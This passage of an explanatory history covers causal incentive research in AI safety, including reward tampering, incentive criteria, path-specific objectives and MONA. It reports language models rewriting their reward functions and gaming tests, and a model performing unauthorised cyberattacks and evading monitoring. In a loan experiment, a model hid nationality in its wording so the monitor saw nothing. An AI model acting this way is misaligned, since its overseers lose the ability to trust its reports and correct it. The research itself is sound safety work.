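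A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probabilities, is the same for every policy. An agent can sometimes still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Whether or not it does so, there is a one-half chance that its reward function will reward a white victory, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

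A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss under an unriggable process, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions. They also prove that any unriggable process gives the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

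Armstrong and colleagues then put the child in a 4-by-3 grid. Money worth 10 lies directly north of the start and a stethoscope worth 1 directly south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move costs 0.1. Until it asks a parent, the agent gives each career equal weight. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times in each setting and compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one that follows whatever the mother would have said. They scored both agents by treating the mother's answer as correct.

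| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

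When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent has learned that asking would lower its reward, so it doesn't ask. When the mother is certain to say banker, the agent wastes 0.4 reward on a visit to hear an answer it could have predicted.

Uninfluenceable learning makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers would therefore have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent's learning is uninfluenceable but the agent ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process, so it has no reason to resist such changes.

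### Fooling the sensors

To show tampering with the inputs, the diagram needs a node for what the reward function observes. The observation O₂ depends on the state of the world and on Θᴼ₂, which describes how the sensors relate to that state. The agent may be able to raise its reward by the path

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. There is one real diamond, so doing the task earns 1 per step, while four fakes can earn 4. But each fake hides part of the view the agent needs to find its way around. If the reward function had a camera of its own, the agent could put fakes in front of that camera without losing any information.

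One remedy is to calculate the reward from the full record of the agent's observations and actions. If a fixed sequence of moves completes the task, some reward function gives reward only for that sequence. Here it would reward the agent only for stepping up, then right, and then stopping. This proves that a solution exists, but a designer who already knew the right moves could program them directly.

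In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that plans ahead needs a model to predict what it will see. In the grid, it can clear its view again by trying to add a fifth fake, so it has to track the real diamond's location to predict well. A reward function based on this belief will not count the fakes. Observations still affect the reward, but only as evidence about the world.

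Rewarding an agent based on its beliefs works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might record 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the original model would then encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour. An agent may have a reason to prevent retraining if it plans for such changes, but not if it ignores them. Using beliefs also doesn't help if the agent's observations never show whether it has completed the task.

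Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that all of these remedies work by cutting causal links, though researchers devised most of them without causal diagrams. Some remedies rely on a value fixed at an earlier step, such as the current reward function. These agents may act inconsistently over time and may lack a reason to learn. Other remedies rely on a hidden quantity that the agent has to infer, such as the intended reward function. In either case, the designers still need a reward function that captures the task, or a way to learn one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues left practical algorithms to future work. DeepMind's path-specific objectives later applied the idea of cutting paths to other problems.

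### Whether trained agents aim at reward

All these results concern agents that maximise reward. Turner (2022) objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, training has not strengthened any tendency to seek it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it might even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot's goals and leave rubbish lying around.

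A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care most about it. Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs typically require the agent to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy a real agent.

The objection does not affect the causal results, because Turner is describing different systems from those of Everitt and colleagues. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without a model of the environment. Most of the agents that Everitt and colleagues specify predict the outcome of every possible policy and choose the best, so they pursue their objective by construction. Turner disputes the further step from "an agent that maximised this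 reward would tamper" to "a system trained on this reward will try to tamper", and the diagrams alone cannot justify it.

Language models weaken Turner's argument. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner now accepts this, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that prefers reward to completing its tasks. The text a model is trained on does seem to matter. In 2025, Anthropic researchers changed how often a model hacked its reward by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens (units of text), though the researchers acknowledge this is a large amount.

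*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes agents that keep learning during deployment from agents whose training stops before it. Everitt and colleagues model the first kind. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to the second, but do not work out the details.

### Tampering and cheating in language models

In an early experiment on reward tampering, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. They did this in fewer than 1% of trials, but neither retraining them to stop gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this study and a 2025 experiment on specification gaming in reasoning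 models. It rates the overall evidence as consistent but weak, and notes that the artificial series of tasks may not resemble normal training.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with a function used for grading. The models took these shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman associates the high rate with reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, and compares it with a rate of 0.6%. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale in its written reasoning. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. These rates combine tampering with other kinds of cheating, so they do not show how common tampering is.

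Çağatan and Zhao did test tampering with inputs separately in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). They converted DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds into text and ran four models for 100 episodes in each. In one gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.26 but scored 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it had watered the plants. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

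It is unclear whether GPT-5-mini was trying to raise its reward, because the prompts mentioned neither the task nor how the reward worked. *Steering RL training* cautions that when models without relevant training appear to hack their reward, they may only be confused about the instructions. Good behaviour can also be accidental. In the off-switch gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it.

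Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, where the effect of reward was clearer. In a boat race, the models should complete laps, but they also earn reward for crossing an arrow in the right direction. Versions with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their reward settled at about 22, while their hidden score was close to zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. This gap did not exist before training. In a gridworld with an absent supervisor, encouraging the model to explore only delayed the cheating. They did not train any models on the tomato task, however, so these results show that training can increase gaming, but not whether it can increase tampering.

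Even gaming does not always emerge. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce it by training Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on programming problems. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to look for exploits. One likely reason is that programming exploits are harder to find than the one in the boat race, which an agent can stumble on within a couple of moves.

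An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 provides the most direct evidence on Turner's objection. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, trained on 80 production environments the researchers knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers concluded that it appeared to seek reward within the current episode. They found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research.

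Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a model that appears to pursue reward, at least when the training environments repeatedly reward cheating. The model also has a short horizon. An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode has a reason to tamper with the function that scores it now, but not to protect or alter the one that will score it in later episodes.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports December 2026 findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of the severe misalignment behind a series of cybersecurity incidents. Simple black-box tests had also failed to uncover the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic researchers trained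 in 2025 to exploit reward models' biases.

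## The joint theory of agent incentives, 2020 to 2021

The work on reward tampering concerned what an agent gains by interfering with its reward function or its sensors. In *Agent Incentives*, published in 2021 at AAAI, a large AI conference, Everitt and colleagues gave tests for four properties of any variable in a causal influence diagram. The variable may be worth observing, it may be worth setting, every good decision may have to depend on it, or the agent may be able to change its utility by influencing it.

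Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Ryan Carey of Oxford, and Eric Langlois of the University of Toronto and DeepMind contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg, were also at DeepMind. The Leverhulme Trust, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a Canadian research council supported the work.

The paper merges the DeepMind preprint of February 2019 with the first Oxford–DeepMind paper, from January 2020, so all four concepts are older than the Causal Incentives Working Group. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) dates the group to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. The dates may be only weeks apart, and neither source mentions a founding event. Carey and Everitt founded the group, which also included researchers from Oxford and Toronto.

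The CV also shows that FHI had a larger role than the author list of *Agent Incentives* suggests. FHI employed Carey as a research fellow from November 2018 to July 2022, and Carey led its AI safety team from 2019. Carey began a doctorate in statistics at Oxford in 2020, which explains why the paper gives Carey's affiliation only as "University of Oxford". In 2019 Carey gave a talk with the same title as the January 2020 paper, "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour", at DeepMind's safety seminar and at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland.

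### Structural causal influence models

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram, in which every variable has a finite number of possible values
- a background variable for each node, which supplies its randomness
- an equation for every node except the decision
- a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of one another

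Because of the last requirement, if two quantities have a common cause, the analyst has to draw that cause as a node.

The missing equation is the policy, which takes the agent's observations and the decision's background variable and returns a decision. The background variable allows the agent to randomise. In a simple model of a recommender system, the decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, the user's opinion O depends on D, and the number of clicks U depends on D and O. Once the system has a policy, all three variables have equations, and an analyst can calculate counterfactuals.

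Everitt and colleagues limit the theory to one decision. The theory still covers a program that makes a single prediction, and also reinforcement learning if the analyst treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision. They needed equations because the closest earlier models supported counterfactuals only about events downstream of the decision, and so could not show how the decision itself would have changed if something before it had been different.

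### Value of information and the minimal reduction

Write V* for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. An observation X is material if the agent does worse without it:

V*(without the arrow X → D) < V*(with the arrow)

A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could observe it. To test a variable X that the agent can't yet observe when making decision D, the analyst first adds the arrow X → D. This works only if the decision does not affect X, because otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.

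The graphical criterion is still the open-path test from 2019. An observation that fails it is "nonrequisite".

The criterion is sound because any optimal policy that uses a nonrequisite observation X has an equally good version that always acts as if X had one particular value. The two do equally well because, given the decision and the other observations, X carries no information about the utilities that the decision can affect.

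Completeness is harder to prove. An open path means that utility can depend on X, but the best decision might be the same whatever the value of X. For example, if rain would spoil a trip equally by car or by train, a forecast would not help the traveller choose between them. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof from 1999. They closed it by constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which X changes the best decision.

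Some of these models work like a cipher. Suppose two fair coins, S₀ and S₁, each come up +1 or −1. The agent observes the first coin and the product of the two:

- X = S₀
- O = S₀ × S₁
- utility = S₁ × D, where D can be −1, 0 or +1

Multiplying the two observations gives S₀ × S₀ × S₁ = S₁, so the policy D = X × O earns 1 every time. Without X, the product O is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the second coin shows, so the agent's expected utility is at most 0. X is therefore worth 1, although it affects utility only through the decision.

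Completeness means that no test could rule out more incentives from the same graph. A real system may still lack an incentive that the graph allows, because the only model that has it may be as artificial as this cipher. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the 2024 thesis, Carey still lists as an open question how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it.

Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Some optimal policy uses only the observations whose arrows remain.

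Everitt and colleagues prove that observations which separately fail the graphical test are also useless together, so deleting all their arrows at once is safe. This is not obvious, because someone with two identical thermometers can throw away either one and still know the temperature, but not both. The graphical test keeps both arrows in this case, because the graph does not show that the readings are identical and each thermometer has an open path to the temperature.

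### Value of control and response incentives

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the equation for X as well as its own policy:

max over policies of E[U] < max over policies and new equations for X of E[U]

The new equation can depend only on X's existing causes. The graphical criterion, unchanged from 2019, is a directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction.

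An older test, from 1986, checked for a path from a variable to utility in the original diagram. It could not exclude the newspaper's arrival in the umbrella example, because a path runs from the newspaper through the umbrella decision to utility. The newer criterion uses the minimal reduction, which deletes the arrow from the newspaper to the decision and leaves no path. This criterion is sound because, however someone changes the newspaper delivery, some optimal policy ignores the newspaper and would do equally well without the change.

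A response incentive concerns what the decision depends on. A policy responds to X if there is some situation in which setting X to another value would change the decision. With ε for the values of all the background variables, this means

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. This excludes responses that don't help the agent. For example, a person might carry a red umbrella when the newspaper comes and a blue one when it doesn't, but they would stay just as dry if they ignored the newspaper.

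The graph allows a response incentive on X if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. Without such a path, changing X cannot change any observation the agent needs, so an optimal policy that uses only those observations will not respond to X. Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but not to an applicant's race.

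### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive, unlike value of control, requires that the agent's decision can influence the variable. The definition compares two expected utilities under an optimal policy, given what the agent has observed:

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility. The left-hand side takes three steps:

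1. Replace the agent's decision with an alternative d, and work out what value X would take.
2. Restore the agent's original decision, but hold X at the value from step 1.
3. Calculate the expected utility.

Any difference between the two sides comes from the decision's influence on X. The incentive exists if, for some set of observations, the two sides differ under every optimal policy.

The graph allows an instrumental control incentive if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change X or changing X cannot change utility. To prove completeness, Carey gives a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision, 1, produces a utility of 1, but holding X at the value it would take under a decision of 0 reduces the utility to 0.

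An appendix to the thesis uses two models to show why the arrows have to be causal. In both, the decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W copies it. U is W + D in the first model and 2D in the second.

| Decision | W | U in the first model | U in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The best decision is 1 in both models. If D stays at 1 but W is held at 0, the value it would have taken under D = 0, utility in the first model falls from 2 to 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W. In the second model, utility is still 2 × 1 = 2, so the agent has no such incentive.

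Both models produce the same data, however long someone watches the agent. Only an experiment that changes W without changing D can distinguish them. Under an older, weaker standard for causal influence diagrams, either diagram would be acceptable for the same situation. Carey shows that similar problems arise upstream of the decision, where an arrow drawn backwards can hide a response incentive.

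Carey also says that W has positive value of control in the first model. This appears to be a mistake if W can only be 0 or 1, because the best decision already sets W to 1 and the agent would gain nothing by setting it directly. An agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without benefiting from more control over it.

### A grade predictor and a content recommender

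In the first of the two cases in *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The program observes the high school and the student's gender, which has no effect on grades in this hypothetical group. Its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

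In the second case, a recommender system chooses posts to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system consults. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later, influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

Applying the four criteria to the main variables shows which incentives each graph allows:

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
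|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade predictor** | | | | |
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| Education | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Recommender** | | | | |
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Does not apply | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding an applicant's race would not improve the program's prediction when the high school is already an input, so race has no value of information. But race affects the high school, and an accurate prediction may have to depend on the high school. Race can therefore have a response incentive even though it is not an input to the program.

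Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had a sensitive variable, such as the person's race or gender, been different. In a model with one decision, every optimal policy violates this standard if and only if the sensitive variable has a response incentive.

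Under the older test, a decision can be counterfactually unfair whenever the sensitive variable has a directed path to it. Race and gender both have such a path, so the program could be unfair with respect to either. The response incentive criterion narrows this to race, because treating men and women differently would not make the program more accurate.

Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the program. This removes the response incentive on race, but in their example it leaves gender as the only input. Gender doesn't help predict grades there, so the program can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. Race also gains value of information, because it would now help the program guess which school an applicant attended. If another input were correlated with race, the unfairness could return.

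The recommender has a possible instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions, because a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could gain by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. The system cannot affect the user's original opinions, so it has no such incentive on them.

To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. This removes the path from influenced opinions to the reward, but the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. The predictions have to concern the user as they were before the system influenced them. If the model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had shifted, it could reward the system for shifting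 opinions again. One solution is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw that post alone.

### Side effects and several decisions

Even the redesigned recommender might change people's opinions by accident, because the posts a user already likes best may also be the most persuasive. To cover such cases, Carey and four co-authors added impact incentives to a journal-length version of the paper, which is a chapter of the thesis.

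An impact incentive is defined relative to a baseline policy, such as showing only posts that change nobody's mind. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from the value it would have under the baseline. The graph allows an impact incentive if the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects the variable to the utility. Both conditions are needed because no policy can move a variable that isn't downstream, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if no utility is downstream.

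Designers can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty from the agent's utility:

utility − λ × (distance of the variable from its baseline value)

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty also gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because the agent can gain by holding it near the baseline. Carey considers this appropriate if, for example, extremist content creators are influencing users and the designers want the recommender to counteract them. It is less appropriate if the designers are happy for users to discover new interests.

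Whether an influence counts as intended or as a side effect can depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with an example based on Q-learning. An agent makes one decision, which affects the next state of the world and, through it, the reward. If the utility in the diagram is the reward, the next state has an instrumental control incentive. But the analyst could instead define the utility as the agent's estimate of the reward, which depends only on the present state and the action. The path to utility then bypasses the next state, and only an impact incentive remains.

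The agent is physically the same in both diagrams. The second diagram has no instrumental control incentive under the graphical criterion, but the agent's influence on the next state may be just as well adapted to raising the reward. A designer could therefore remove an incentive from the diagram without making the agent any safer.

The journal-length version also extends the concepts to agents that make several decisions. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. An agent that has entered 9 as the first digit has an incentive to control the second digit. An agent that has entered 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever it enters next. Carey therefore distinguishes four claims about an incentive at a particular decision, from strongest to weakest:

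- It exists whatever policy the agent follows at its other decisions.
- It exists under every optimal policy.
- It exists under at least one optimal policy.
- It exists under at least one policy of any kind.

The incentive to control the second digit satisfies every claim except the strongest. An analyst can rule out even the weakest claim by treating the agent's other decisions as chance variables and applying the criterion for one decision. This works for response, instrumental control and impact incentives, so the criteria remain sound when there are several decisions, although Carey does not prove that they are complete for the stronger claims.

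### The search for a complete criterion

Researchers have tried to find a criterion for value of information that is also complete for several decisions. In 2000, Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a criterion that repeats the deletion step. The analyst removes one nonrequisite arrow, tests the others again because the removal can make another arrow useless, and continues until every remaining arrow passes. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the deleted arrows carry no useful information, but they did not prove that every remaining arrow could carry some.

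*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) supplied the missing half of the proof for a large class of diagrams. A diagram is soluble if the agent can order its decisions so that it can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. An agent that remembers everything always meets this condition, and an agent that forgets only what no longer matters can meet it too.

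Suppose a person hides a key and must find it later with no memory of where it is. The best rule for hiding the key and the best rule for looking depend on each other. This problem is insoluble in the technical sense, although the person can find the key every time by always using the same drawer.

Even in soluble diagrams, the cipher method from the one-decision proof can fail, because a later decision may make an earlier observation unnecessary. In a small graph Carey uses as an example, an agent sees a coin, writes a 0 or a 1 on a note, and later sees both the coin and the note before naming the coin's side. Seeing the coin the first time is worthless because the agent can see it again.

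Van Merwijk and colleagues make the first observation valuable by adding a second task. Two random bits are hidden in positions 0 and 1, and at the later decision the agent sees only the bit in the position written on the note. The agent then answers with a position and a bit, earning one point if the position matches the coin and another if the bit is correct for that position.

An agent that sees the coin before writing the note can copy it and earn 2 every time. If it writes the note without seeing the coin, the note matches half the time, and the agent still earns 2. When the note doesn't match, the agent's best option is to name the coin's position and guess the bit, which earns 1.5 on average. The agent's overall average is then 1.75, so seeing the coin before writing the note is worth 0.25. For longer chains of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues join many such tasks into a "tree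 of systems".

Their result covers observations of chance variables, but not an agent's memory of its own decisions. If the person with the key could remember the hiding place, the graphical test would keep the arrow from hiding to looking, even though the memory would be useless because the person could always use the same drawer.

A remembered decision can be valuable if it carries information that the agent would otherwise lose. In another of Carey's examples, the agent sees a coin before its first decision but not before its second, and earns 1 if the second matches the coin. The agent can succeed every time by copying the coin in its first decision and then copying that decision in its second. If it can't remember the first decision, it succeeds only half the time. The diagram is insoluble, and none of the earlier criteria could be used to determine whether the memory might matter.

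Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published the strongest test for insoluble diagrams in 2020. It shows that certain observations are useless if several conditions hold. When a condition fails, the observation may be useful, or the test may be too weak to show that it is useless. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024), Carey, Lee and Robin Evans proved that some of the conditions are necessary, so observations can matter when those conditions fail. None of the three was at DeepMind. Lee was at Seoul National University, and Evans supervised Carey's doctorate at Oxford.

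They left open whether the remaining conditions are also necessary. The thesis includes graphs on which the usual method of constructing an example fails, and these might show that the test is incomplete. A complete criterion would let analysts rule out unsafe or unfair incentives in more systems with imperfect memory. Carey describes the problem as "at least mildly relevant" to causal work on AI safety.

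## Manipulation, fairness and shutdown, from 2021

*Agent Incentives* gave tests for finding incentives in a diagram, but only brief suggestions for removing harmful ones. Over the next two years, Ryan Carey, Tom Everitt and several new co-authors applied the theory to three problems: systems that manipulate their users, programs that widen gaps between groups, and agents that resist shutdown.

### Delicate parts of the environment

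Designers of a recommender system would find it hard to specify which political beliefs users should hold, and might think it wrong to try. But if they leave beliefs out of the reward, the system may still gain by changing them, because people with predictable tastes are easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective under which the system gains nothing from such changes. Sebastian Farquhar was at both Oxford and DeepMind. The work's funders included DeepMind, the Leverhulme Trust, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and a British doctoral training centre for cybersecurity.

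They call a part of the environment delicate if it has two properties:

- **Subtle.** It is hard to specify a reward for it.
- **Manipulable.** Deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

Users' beliefs are subtle because nobody has an acceptable ranking of them. In other cases, the designers know what they want but can't enforce it. For example, if the reward function is delicate, an agent that alters it may also remove the penalty for doing so. The law can also be an obstacle, since rewarding a trading program for moving a market price could amount to market manipulation.

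Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that influence without a purpose is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare something stable but delicate to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and others influence them in many different directions. Stability is hard to prove, although a single example can show that something is unstable.

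### How the objective works

A path-specific objective counts only the utility that an action produces along chosen causal paths. Write Z for the delicate part of the environment and S for the rest. The designer picks a default action, ā, and scores each possible action a by

utility when the agent takes a, but Z develops as it would have under ā

The calculation has four steps:

1. Predict how Z would develop after the default action.
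2. Simulate what happens to S and the rewards after action a, with Z following that prediction.
3. Add up the rewards.
4. Repeat for the other actions and choose the one with the highest total.

The predicted values of Z must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being assessed, or the incentive returns. If this condition holds, no path leads from the action through Z to utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

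Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself, and then takes the short way for 10. Under a path-specific objective, the agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then doesn't raise a plan's score, so the agent goes the long way.

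This agent still reacts to changes it did not aim for. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person by mistake. It earned 1.43 on average, because it took advantage of its own accidents. When each push carried a penalty of 11 that the agent did not know about, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The designers could have added the penalty directly to the reward in such a simple world, but the method is for cases where they wouldn't know what to penalise.

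To predict Z, the designer can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. Several earlier remedies for reward tampering fit this scheme. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function holds the delicate part fixed, and a counterfactual reward function relies on a trusted policy. These remedies therefore also need stability, though their inventors had not said so.

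The objective is difficult to estimate outside a simulation. Suppose an action changes S, and the new S affects both the next reward and the next Z. Estimating the objective requires the reward that follows from action a together with the Z that follows from action ā. No experiment can produce both at once, because S takes only one value in reality. A designer with a simulator can run the two cases separately and combine the results. Experiments are enough to estimate effects over a single time step.

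### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommender was a small neural network that chose articles for ten users at a time and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return. All users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. This gave an advantage to recommenders that had made their users more predictable.

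The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as fair game, since a business may try to win loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decided which recommenders survived, so that it no longer counted clicks gained by shifting preferences. They compared all three ways of predicting Z over 100 runs:

- Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training with each method. The trusted policy, which recommended articles at random, did slightly better than the other two.
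- Accuracy barely changed.
- Loyalty changed about as fast as before.
- Training took less than 15% longer.

They plot the reduction in drift but don't give a number for it. Some drift remained under every method, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because users always grew more interested in what they saw. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, so it shifts their tastes whether or not it has an incentive to. Preferences in this simulation are therefore unstable, and the method does not make the recommender safe.

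For a real recommender, the designers would also have to draw a causal graph of its users, measure things that are hard to observe, such as beliefs, and decide which influences are acceptable. The first two problems don't arise in the simulation because its programmers wrote the causal rules.

### MONA and short-sighted training

Three years later, Farquhar led a team of seven at DeepMind that used a similar idea to train language models (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, *MONA*, 2025). Their method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), was meant to prevent cheating that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward that the agent doesn't deserve.

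Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, and it must not depend on what happens next. The agent can still learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA led to a lower measured reward but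 better code. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that, under MONA, easy tests earned no credit for the later code reward.

In the second experiment, on hidden messages, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the first model to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the applicant's debt as very low relative to income. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little to spare.

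The penalty for mentioning nationality was close to zero under both methods, so the monitor detected nothing. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality. The monitor probably did not cause the ordinary model to hide the information, because in one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still conveyed it through tone.

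For the third experiment, the researchers adapted a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

The ban on using real outcomes mattered. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, and the agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. This version restored a causal path from the summary through the later decision to the agent's reward.

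MONA does not stop cheating that takes a single action, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer would not understand. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first, would have been hard to learn with MONA. Because MONA rules out such strategies, the team did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

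### How much MONA owes to the theory

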